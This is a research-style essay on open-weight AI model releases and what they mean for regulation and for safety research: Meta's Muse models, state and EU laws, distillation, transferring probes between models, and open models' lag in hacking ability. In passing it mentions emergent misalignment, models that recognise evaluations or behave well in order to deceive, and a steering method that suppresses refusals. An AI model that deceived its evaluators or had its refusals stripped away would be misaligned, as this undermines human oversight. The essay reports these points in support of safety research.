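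If these accounts are right, an American company with a model that is good at hacking could avoid the tests by publishing its weights, the only kind of release it can't reverse. The incentive to do this is weak while the tests are voluntary, though industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping them would be risky. It would be much stronger if Congress made testing compulsory and kept the exemption. On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators called for a law to make testing of the most advanced American models permanent.

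The exemption can't have been Meta's main reason for returning to open weights. Zuckerberg (2026) made the case for open weights in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July, a week before the meeting. Meta then launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model on 5 August, the day after the meeting. Ramkumar also reports that Meta might not have needed to submit its closed models at all, in which case the exemption gave it no benefit.

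Political standing may have mattered more to Meta than any particular rule. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Meta hoped its open models would help it argue for government support. In his August letter, Zuckerberg made many requests of Washington, including looser rules on training data and faster construction of data centres. But the government's support has limits. Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies in August.

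Companies on both sides of the open-weight debate argue for policies that would also help their business. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, wants mandatory safety reviews of both open and closed models and warns that capable open models could help people make biological weapons. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, has urged the government not to restrict open weights too early. These business interests don't make either argument wrong, but the two men's positions are weak evidence about the actual risk.

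### Distillation and training data

A developer can distill a rival's model without having its weights, by sending a large number of prompts to the rival's service and training its own model on the replies. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of improperly extracting data from American models in this way. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation and Chinese open models, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

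Zuckerberg took the other side in his August letter, defending the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and arguing that America could not lead in open models if it restricted distillation. This is a fairly new position for Meta, which restricted distillation under its Llama 2 licence. According to Financial Express, Meta now lets developers distil smaller models from Muse Spark Open.

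A company that is behind its rivals has an interest in being allowed to learn from their models, which a company that is ahead has an interest in preventing. The principle Zuckerberg defended would help Meta catch up, so here too the stated reason can't be separated from the company's interest. Patience also sees a commercial interest here, but cites a weak example, Meta's distillation of Glimmer from Muse Spark. Meta needs nobody's permission to learn from its own model.

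He also complained that American developers face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones. He didn't list the restrictions, so it's hard to judge how much they matter. Copyright is probably one of them, but developers face copyright claims over closed models too. If the restrictions make all American models worse, they don't explain why a company would release one model's weights and withhold another's.

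Publishing a model's weights makes it easier to copy through distillation, because the developer can't close the account of someone who runs the model on their own computer. But if Moonshot did copy American models through their developers' services, keeping weights private gives less protection than companies might hope. A company that expects rivals to copy its models anyway gives up less by publishing the weights.

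### What the law asks of a developer who publishes weights

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act exempts genuinely free and open models from some of the documentation that developers must otherwise prepare, Constantin explains. The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover. At Meta's recent rate of advertising revenue, the maximum fine would be about $7 billion, though a fine that large is unlikely.

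Constantin argues that the exemption rewards what Meta did in October, when it published a weaker model and withheld a stronger one. But Muse Spark Open may not qualify. Its licence may not count as free and open, because it requires large companies to make a separate agreement with Meta. The model may also have taken too much computation to train. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token. With 42 billion active parameters, Muse Spark Open would pass 10^25 calculations after about 40 trillion tokens, roughly as many as Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. Glimmer, which has an Apache 2.0 licence, is more likely to qualify.

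European law may help explain why Meta excluded EU residents from the Llama 4 licence, but not why it apparently left that exclusion out of the Muse licence while still refusing to sign the EU AI Act's code of practice.

Three American states have passed laws with nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The laws cover "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and place heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer based elsewhere must comply if people in the state can use its models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

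| State law | Takes effect | Yearly independent audit | Lawsuits by private parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's TFAIA (SB 53) | January 2026 | No | Employees may sue over retaliation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | Barred |
| Illinois's AISMA (SB 315) | January 2027 | From 2028, for large developers | Barred |

The Illinois governor signed the newest of these laws on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also issue a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law also requires audits and sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).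 Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, so a person harmed by a modified copy of an open model could not sue the developer under it.

These duties appear to depend on computing power, revenue and deployment, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. A company therefore can't avoid them by keeping a model closed, and they don't explain why Meta published one Muse model and withheld another. They may not apply to Muse Spark Open at all. By the same rule of thumb, its initial training would have needed about 400 trillion tokens to pass the states' threshold, though later training also counts. If such a model did pass it, the Illinois law would require the developer to publish its transparency report before releasing the weights.

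## What happens to safety research when a model family stops or changes?

When a company stops publishing weights, researchers keep the models they have already downloaded but can't download newer ones. This loss grows with time, because tools made for the old models don't fit newer ones and the old models become less representative of the systems people use. How much this matters depends on how many researchers relied on the model family and what they wanted to find out.

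### Which models researchers use

Nobody appears to have counted how many safety papers use each model family. The nearest substitute, Dunivin's *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), covers science as a whole. It searched 21 million articles for the names of language models and used trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from papers that only mentioned one. This produced 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

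Dunivin treats the use of a single model family as a rough sign that a paper is applied work, and the use of several as a rough sign that it studies AI itself. Papers that use several families are closer to safety research, though they also include a lot of ordinary benchmarking. The table covers the first half of 2026, and its last column combines the two groups.

| Family | Papers using one family | Papers using several | All papers |
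|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% | 48% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% | 18% |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% | 10% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% | 8% |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% | 4% |

More than a year after Meta released Llama 4, about three in ten papers that used a language model still used a Llama model. These figures are approximate, since the classifier used to identify whether a paper's authors had used a model was right about 89% of the time. The share for gpt-oss is probably already out of date, because papers appear well after the experiments they describe. Dunivin expects it to rise.

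Llama's share of the papers that use several model families fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in 2026. Qwen's rapid improvement is a likelier cause than Meta's decision to close Muse Spark. Meta made that decision in April 2026 and the data end in June, so it can't explain much of the drop. The switch to Chinese models was also uneven. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Papers in the latter group used other open-weight models, such as Llama and Gemma, about twice as often (18.5%). American release policies therefore still matter a good deal to researchers outside China, despite Qwen's lead in the overall count.

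Downloads and derivatives show the same shift, though they measure use by companies and hobbyists as well as researchers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Llama's share of new derivatives (fine-tuned or otherwise adapted copies) fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, by which time Qwen had 69%. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of the text processed by open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, where zero means that no Llama model was among the ten most used open models. Customers could leave Llama within a year, while researchers were still publishing work on it in 2026. Publication delays account for part of the difference, but researchers, unlike customers who buy text by the token, also have tools and earlier results tied to a model.

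Some download statistics do not show this attachment. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of Hugging Face downloads before late 2022 and have lost much of that share since. Its figures include a download only if the model is less than a year old, to exclude automated downloads of obsolete models. This limit is reasonable for studying market power, but it can hide dependence on a model family, which drops out of the figures twelve months after its last release, however many research groups still use it.

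The one figure specific to safety research comes from *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that the law should make leading AI companies publish small versions of their models. The paper claims that more than 60 peer-reviewed studies used Llama derivatives for work on attacks, defences or interpretability. It gives no counting method alongside the claim, and one of its examples, LlamaGuard, is Meta's own work. The figure makes it plausible that safety researchers relied heavily on Llama, but it can't show what share of them did.

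### What they use the weights for

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, read 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed a model's weights. They searched for eight model families and took up to 100 of the most cited papers for each, so the number of papers per family doesn't measure its popularity. Researchers fine-tuned the model in 67% of the 258 papers and examined its internals in 27%. For comparison, the study also covered 137 papers that used closed models, in which researchers did almost nothing but write prompts. Some providers of closed models offer fine-tuning, but they disclose so little about the process that Miller and colleagues think most work done that way has limited scientific value.

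Closing a model family would affect some safety researchers more than others. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classifies 32.5% of safety papers from 2025 as interpretability and understanding, down from 55.9% in 2020, and another 60% as robustness, defences, capability control or threat modelling. Most work that requires weights is in the first group. Researchers in the second can often attack a model through its API, though more slowly and without gradients, so closing a family would hinder their work but not end it.

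### Old Llamas in new studies

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark from November 2026, shows how a gap in releases affects study design. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated situations too. Other groups had already demonstrated the effect in Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, so it isn't specific to one company's training.

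The researchers chose their main models by a rule they had fixed in advance. From each of those four families, they took the newest dense model as of September 2026 that was trained to follow instructions and had between 4 and 70 billion parameters. The selected models included Qwen3.8-27B from August 2026, Gemma 4 31B from April 2026, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which was 21 months old at the cut-off. Llama 4 did not qualify because its models are mixtures of experts. Muse Glimmer was recent and of a suitable size, but it did not qualify because it isn't part of the Llama family.

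The rule is good because it stops researchers from picking the models that give the most striking results. But it makes the Llama comparison hard to interpret. If Llama 3.3 turned out to be easier to corrupt than Qwen3.8, the cause could be Meta's training methods or the 20 months of general progress between the two releases. The newer Qwen and Gemma models also have a reasoning mode, which Llama 3.3 lacks. The researchers switched it off to make the models more comparable, so they tested the newer models without an ability that many people use them for.

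Other recent work relies on models of similar age. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) studies the internals of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B to see how safety behaviour relates to the language of the conversation. *CircuitKIT* (2026) is a software package for finding circuits, the groups of model components that carry out a particular task. Its developers tested it on six families, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small.

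| Study | Date | Llama model | Its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MIB* | April 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | 9 months |
| *CircuitKIT* | July 2026 | Llama 3.2 1B | 22 months |
| *When Safety Speaks a Language* | August 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | 25 months |
| *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* | November 2026 | Llama 3.3 70B | 23 months |

Four studies are not a representative sample. AuditBench, also from 2026 and built on Llama 3.3 70B, fits the pattern too.

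Meta's release policy can only be part of the explanation, however. Two of the 2026 studies used Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 after Google and Alibaba had both published newer models, so researchers often stay with an old model when they don't have to. *When Safety Speaks a Language* suggests that ready-made tools are one reason. Its researchers trained their own 60 sparse autoencoders to cover every layer of the Llama and Qwen models, but for all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B they could use the ones from Gemma Scope. Such tools soften the effect of a halt in releases at first, but they leave researchers with more to rebuild when they eventually switch models.

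Researchers who study written reasoning also depend on one generation of models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes three levels of reasoning effort that a user can select with a short instruction. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the larger model scores 56.3% at the low level, 80.4% at medium and 95.8% at high. A researcher can therefore change how much the model reasons while keeping the weights the same, and read the whole chain of thought each time. That experiment will work just as well in 2028, but OpenAI hasn't released the weights of a later general-purpose model. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the experiment on the company's newer models to find out whether written reasoning has become a less reliable sign of what those models will do.

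### Why a tool for one model fails on another

A probe for a language model is a list of numbers, one for each activation at a chosen point in the model. A researcher multiplies each number by its matching activation and adds up the products. A high total means the probe has detected what it was trained to detect. A steering vector is a similar list, which the researcher adds to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour.

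In both gpt-oss models, the main list of activations has 2,880 entries, so a probe made for the larger model would run on the smaller one without an error. Its answers would be meaningless, because the two models were trained separately and nothing made entry 1,000 stand for the same thing in both. Between most models, the lists differ in length, so a probe made for one can't run on the other at all.

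Researchers try to get round this by learning a translation. In *PRISM* (2026), they run the same harmless texts through a smaller model and its larger sibling and record the activations of each. They then look for a matrix *W* and a list *b* such that

*x*(large) ≈ *W* *x*(small) + *b*.

To avoid fitting noise, they first reduce each model's activations to the main directions in which they vary, and use a form of regression that penalizes large entries in *W*. A steering vector *v* from the small model becomes *Wv* in the large one. The constant *b* cancels because a steering vector is the difference between two sets of activations, and *b* is the same in both.

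Moving a probe requires translating in the other direction, from the new model's activations to the old model's. Suppose *w* is a probe for the old model, *x* is an activation vector from the new model, and *M* is the matrix that translates it. Applying the old probe to the translated activations gives *w* · (*Mx*), which equals (*M*ᵀ*w*) · *x*, where *M*ᵀ is *M* with its rows and columns swapped. So *M*ᵀ*w* is a probe that works directly on the new model, to the extent that the translation is accurate. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses this method to move probes among Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and compares each one with a probe trained on the receiving model. It also finds that the direction best at detecting a property isn't the one best at changing behaviour, so a steering vector may not transfer even when a probe does.

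In one of that study's experiments, the researchers wanted to separate questions a model would answer correctly from those it wouldn't. The second group included both wrong answers and refusals, and refusals made up 92% of it for Qwen but only 68% for Gemma. A probe moved from one model to the other would therefore be detecting a somewhat different thing, even if the matrix translated perfectly between them.

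All these methods require the activations of both models, so they could help a researcher move from Llama 3.3 to Muse Glimmer, whose weights Meta has published, but not to the original Muse Spark. For example, *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) describes how to suppress refusals in one model with a steering vector made for another. The method translates the first model's activations into the second model's terms, applies the vector there, and translates the resulting change back.

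### How well the translations work

Tools work best on a new model when it is an altered copy of the old one. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), researchers deleted some of the weights in two Gemma models and then applied Google's original autoencoders. The autoencoder for Gemma 3 1B failed to reproduce 1.1% of the variation in the intact model's activations. With half the weights gone, this error rose to 2.4% under Wanda, a pruning method that takes account of how strongly each weight's input is usually active, and to 7.7% under a cruder method that removes the smallest weights. The autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B started with a much larger error, 26.7%, and crude pruning of half the weights doubled it to 53.3%.

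*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reported a similar result earlier on Gemma 2 2B. Autoencoders trained on the original model did about as well on a pruned copy as new ones trained for it, with only a modest loss in reconstruction quality. This should help anyone who works on modified copies of a downloaded model. It also gives some hope that autoencoders will transfer between models that differ only in their later training, as Muse Spark Open and Muse Spark 1.3 do.

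Results are less consistent for separately trained siblings. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B to make the larger model reply in another language. The transferred vectors worked nearly as well as the 9B model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others, with few in between, so an average would hide the difference. A safety researcher who moves a "deception" vector to a new model has to test that vector, since success with a dozen others is little evidence that it will work.

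*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that steering vectors can be moved between two models when both arrange words in similar ways in the final step, where a model turns its activations into a choice of word. The experiments moved vectors between models of different sizes within two families. They reduced toxic replies in GPT-2 models and steered other behaviours in Llama 3 models, where the prompts asked the model to choose between two options. Models from one family are more likely to meet the condition than models from different companies. Researchers may have lost this advantage when Meta changed from Llama to Muse, though nobody has published a test of that.

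The most ambitious attempt, *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), works across model families. It gives each model an adapter that translates its activations into a common space. The researchers trained one autoencoder in that space on 400,000 sets of activations from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 models, and it left 13.2% to 14.5% of the variation unexplained for those four. They then connected OLMo, which was not in the autoencoder's training data, and 10.6% of the variation was left unexplained.

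That result is impressive, but it measures error only inside the common space, so it doesn't count anything lost when the adapter converts activations into that space. The group partly addressed this by putting the reconstructed activations back into the models and measuring how much worse they became at predicting text, a loss it describes as modest. A good average is little evidence that the method preserves a rare and subtle feature such as a hidden loyalty. If the approach holds up, a researcher who changes model families would need one new adapter instead of a whole set of autoencoders, but would still need the new model's weights.

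### What has to be rebuilt

Research methods are easier to transfer to a new model family than the tools made with them. CircuitKIT ran the same search for circuits on all six families without adjusting it for any of them. The search covered two tasks, identifying who receives something in a sentence and completing a span of years with a later year. Each search took between 86 and 366 seconds on 256 examples. The largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, so these results don't show how much computing time it would take to study Muse Spark Open. Still, a group that knows how to find circuits in Llama can start looking for them in Qwen straight away.

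Old code makes it harder to extend a study to new models. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reports an attempt to repeat a study of GPT-2 and Pythia and extend it to Llama 3.1 8B. The original code was spread over several branches, and many scripts needed significant changes before they would run. The researchers could add Llama only because TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, already supported it. For a new architecture, somebody has to write that support first.

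Researchers who train autoencoders on a new model also can't expect to recover the features they labelled in the old one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, lists instability among the known failures of autoencoders, meaning that two trained on the same model from different random starting points can learn different features. A group that spent a year labelling the features of Llama 3.1 would have to find and check the important ones again in a new model. Fine-tuning work is less affected. To rebuild a model organism, a researcher can fine-tune a new model on the old training examples, then test whether it has acquired the flaw.

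### Comparisons that break off

Many safety questions are about how models change over time, such as whether they are getting better at recognising tests or whether newer ones hide their reasoning more. To answer these questions by studying models' internals, a researcher needs to make the same measurement on several generations from the same developer.

Meta's open-weight releases have a gap where a continuous series would have been most useful. Apollo Research found that the original Muse Spark recognised evaluations more often than any other model it had tested. A researcher who had tracked the internal signs of this recognition through Llama 2, 3 and 4 would want to examine Muse Spark next, but can't do so without its weights. Glimmer is a poor substitute because it differs from Llama 3.3 in size and age, and because Meta distilled it from a larger model. If Glimmer shows stronger signs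 of test recognition, any of these differences could be the reason.

Researchers can still compare behaviour through an API for as long as the developer keeps both models in service. Google has so far continued to release open-weight Gemma models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* includes two Gemma 3 models as well as Gemma 4, although the models differ in size as well as generation.

### How quickly a model ages

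A rough calculation shows how far a studied model can fall behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that is 4 months behind the leading closed model. After *t* further months without a successor, the gap in points is

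14 × (4 + *t*) / 12.

In this illustration, a hypothetical model is about 5 points behind on release day and about 23 points behind after 16 months. The calculation assumes steady progress, but actual progress comes in jumps when new models are released. The index also covers general ability rather than the particular abilities that worry safety researchers.

By the same formula, regular releases also leave researchers behind for much of the time. If the company published a new model every year, always 4 months behind, the gap would grow to about 19 points just before each release and then fall back to 5. So at 16 months, a researcher without a successor model is only slightly worse off than one at the end of an ordinary yearly cycle. The greater harm comes if the halt continues, because after two years the gap is about 33 points and no release is due to narrow it.

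When a model family falls behind, it becomes less useful for studying behaviours that need a certain level of ability. A model that can't carry out a long task can't sabotage one convincingly, so Gemma 3 27B, a weak agent, would have been a poor subject for a study of dishonest agents. MIB applies the same reasoning to interpretability, treating an analysis of how a model does a task as meaningful only if the model does the task well. It also cautions that GPT-2 Small, which interpretability researchers have studied extensively, may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data.

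### Licences and long projects

A model family can also continue under terms that don't suit its existing users. For example, a team split between Boston and Paris could not simply move a joint project from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, because of Llama 4's EU exclusion. The revenue clause for Muse Spark Open could deter a company-funded group from sharing the altered models that other researchers need to check its results.

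Academic projects make these problems worse because they run for years. A doctoral student who began a three-year project on Llama in January 2025, for example, would naturally have expected more models, since Meta had released four sets in the previous nine months, from Llama 3 to Llama 3.3. Llama 4 came out three months later, but its models would have been too large for the student's budget. Meta then released no main-line model with open weights for sixteen months. The next one belonged to a new family, and by then more than half the project was over. The student could have switched to Qwen in the meantime, but she would have had to rebuild every model-specific tool. Meta said nothing publicly in January 2025 that would have led her to plan for this.

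A new model can cause this problem even if its weights are open. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights in April 2026, the student's autoencoders still wouldn't have worked on it, though she could have trained new ones.

### When an old model is good enough

Some researchers will reasonably reply that they don't need the latest model. Much of biology relies on fruit flies and mice, and researchers can learn more from a cheap, familiar model with good tools than from an expensive new one that nobody understands yet.

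A finding that an effect can happen at all still holds after a model family stops or changes. For example, several groups have shown emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad effects, in four model families. Later releases can change how common or strong the effect is, but they can't undo the finding that it can happen.

Old models are also useful for testing research methods. AuditBench can show that a technique fails to find a flaw deliberately planted in Llama 3.3, which leaves little reason to trust that technique on a larger model. Success is less informative, since a newer model might hide the same flaw better. A model's age is even an advantage here, because other groups have already measured the model and can check each other's results on identical weights.

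The case is more mixed for claims about how language models work in general. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) describes several ways a mechanism might correspond across models, such as appearing at a similar stage of training but in a different place. The paper's experiments support this to a degree. Developmental milestones were very consistent between training runs of the same model with different random seeds, and highly correlated between different models, with some differences in timing. A basic mechanism that develops the same way in so many models is probably present in the next one too. There is less reason to expect this of behaviour that depends on a company's own later training, such as how a model refuses requests.

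Researchers can't use old models to learn how often a current product lies or resists correction, whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning, or how it does something the old models can't do. The alternatives are also weakest on these questions, since ordinary behavioural tests and safety training, Barez and colleagues argue, are not robust to a model that behaves well in order to deceive. A researcher could suppress every sign of test recognition in Llama 3.3 and learn something about the method, but would not learn whether Muse Spark behaves well only because it notices the test.

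## Can other developers' open models fill the gap?

A researcher who can't get the weights of Meta's or OpenAI's newest model can still download many others. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest ones, which trail the best closed models by roughly four months on general tests and somewhat longer on hacking. That is close enough for a lot of safety research, but most of these models are too large for a university group to retrain, and researchers can't use any of them to find out how Muse Spark or ChatGPT behaves.

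### The supply in November 2026

The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' comparison of open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, as of 22 November 2026. Each score combines nine tests, most of them long tasks in programming, office work or science. The licence details come from press accounts, Epoch AI's labels for earlier versions and a separate openness ranking by Artificial Analysis. A dash means that none of these sources covers the point.

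| Model | Developer | Parameters (active) | Licence | Published besides the weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Custom, with conditions for large companies | Technical report on K3, its base | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 552 billion (16 billion) | Unrestricted for V4 Flash | – | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 753 billion (40 billion) | Unrestricted for GLM-5 | – | 32 |
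| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, US | 594 billion (17 billion) | – | – | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi, China | 1 trillion (42 billion) | – | – | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 1.1 trillion (52 billion) | Custom, with limits on hosting for others | Compressed version | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 27 billion (all) | – | – | 20 |
| K2 Horizon | Institute of Foundation Models, UAE | 375 billion (23 billion) | – | – | 18 |
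| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia, US | 120 billion (12 billion) | Permissive | Much of the training data; training code | 14 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Ai2, US | 32 billion (all) | Permissive | All training data; training code | None |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss AI Initiative | 70 billion (all) | Permissive | All training data; training code | None |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is far ahead, and Tencent's Hy4, which scores 35, is the only other open model above 33. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranks the larger models by a different index, and the twelve it lists in detail all come from Chinese developers. Both lists are incomplete, and Meta's Muse Spark Open appears in neither, though it also isn't among the four open models that Artificial Analysis names as the most capable.

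Few researchers could do much with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top open model on the Agent Arena leaderboard. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes in a four-bit version, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Retraining the whole model would take about 22 terabytes of memory, or 280 chips with 80 gigabytes each, assuming the eight bytes per parameter implied by Solaiman and colleagues' figure for Llama.

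Most research groups will find substitutes near the bottom of the table. By the same calculation, three of those chips would be enough to retrain Qwen3.8 27B. Mistral AI also offers three small dense models under Apache 2.0, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Apertus 70B is the same size as the Llama model that AuditBench used.

In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) used its index to compare several models of about 30 to 35 billion parameters. Meta's Muse Glimmer scored 35, Qwen3.6 35B A3B scored 32 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 24. So one of the best small replacements for a Llama model also comes from Meta. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 24 too, although Artificial Analysis (2026) had given it 33 in May. Its weights hadn't changed, so the drop presumably reflects a revision of the index, and scores from different versions can't be compared.

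### How Epoch AI arrived at four months

How far open-weight models lag depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the best model in the world from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it counted the time since the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. In an earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months. The gap on its capabilities index grew from about 7 points to 8.

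"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch repeatedly drew random samples of its benchmark results, repeating some and omitting others, and recalculated every model's score each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these samples, so it could qualify while probably being worse, especially if its score was uncertain. When Epoch instead required the open model to have a higher score, the lag rose to six months.

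Epoch also thinks its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder on the public ones. Closed companies also sometimes withhold their best models.

Open models can also be only a few months behind closed ones and still be much less capable than the best of them. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, a closed model only 3.4 months older. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on the same index, while GLM-5.2 scored 51. Even if the average lag is short, researchers who want to study abilities that appeared in the latest closed models still have to wait for an open model that has them.

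### The lag in hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in one dangerous ability, hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models. The first part gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which tested skills such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

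The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. AISI's main example involves 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking even when it was new.

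AISI combines the two results into a lag of four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had indicated a lag of six to ten months. AISI regards the networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The networks also have no active defenders, so they are a more reliable guide to how the models compare with each other than to how the models would perform against a well-protected company.

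The narrowing may not last. GLM-5.2 caught up with closed models from before April 2026, the month when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances AISI had seen. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM-5.3 scored as high on Epoch's own hacking index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The tests differ, so these results don't show that the lag grew, but they give no sign that it kept shrinking.

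CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar view of the difference in ability. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later jointly tested Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 but also trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reports.

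These models are still capable. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 per release across six releases. Researchers who want to examine hacking ability inside a model, and can't do so with OpenAI's newest ones, can usefully study GLM-5.3 instead, though they won't learn what the extra ability in GPT-6.2 Astra looks like.

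### How far behind is the best American open model?

Epoch's average tracks the best open model at any given time, which in 2026 has been a Chinese one. Epoch's published scores allow a rough estimate of how far American open models lagged in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released on 5 August, scored 140.79. A 17 December 2024 version of OpenAI's closed o1 had already scored 142.83, so gpt-oss-120b was at least seven and a half months behind by the stricter test.

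Alibaba released an updated Qwen3 235B, which scored 145.81, eleven days before gpt-oss-120b came out. The closed o3 had scored 147.27 in April, a little more than three months before the Qwen3 update. On these scores, the American lag was therefore about four months longer than the Chinese one. The difference is uncertain because Epoch's interval for gpt-oss-120b runs from 135 to 148, which includes o3's score.

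By late May 2026, gpt-oss-120b was no longer the best American open model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, scored 48 on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 39 for Gemma 4 31B and 33 for gpt-oss-120b. Kimi K2.6 scored 54. The American lag was therefore shorter than the figure of about 17 months based on gpt-oss-120b, but Epoch's table has no score for Gemma 4 from which to calculate it.

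Inkling 2 Small was the highest-scoring American model in the November comparison, 15 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro. A researcher restricted to American weights therefore gives up a good deal of capability compared with Kimi, but less compared with the other Chinese models, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 scored only one or two points above Inkling. Converting the 15-point gap into months of progress would require scores for older closed models on the same version of the index.

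### How steady are the substitutes?

Alibaba has already kept some of its models closed, much as Meta did in April. Epoch lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from the spring of 2026, as available only through an API, even as Qwen became the most widely used open family in research. By November, Artificial Analysis listed a 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 as downloadable, so Alibaba has opened a very large model again. A researcher who switched from Llama to Qwen to avoid policy changes would still have faced them.

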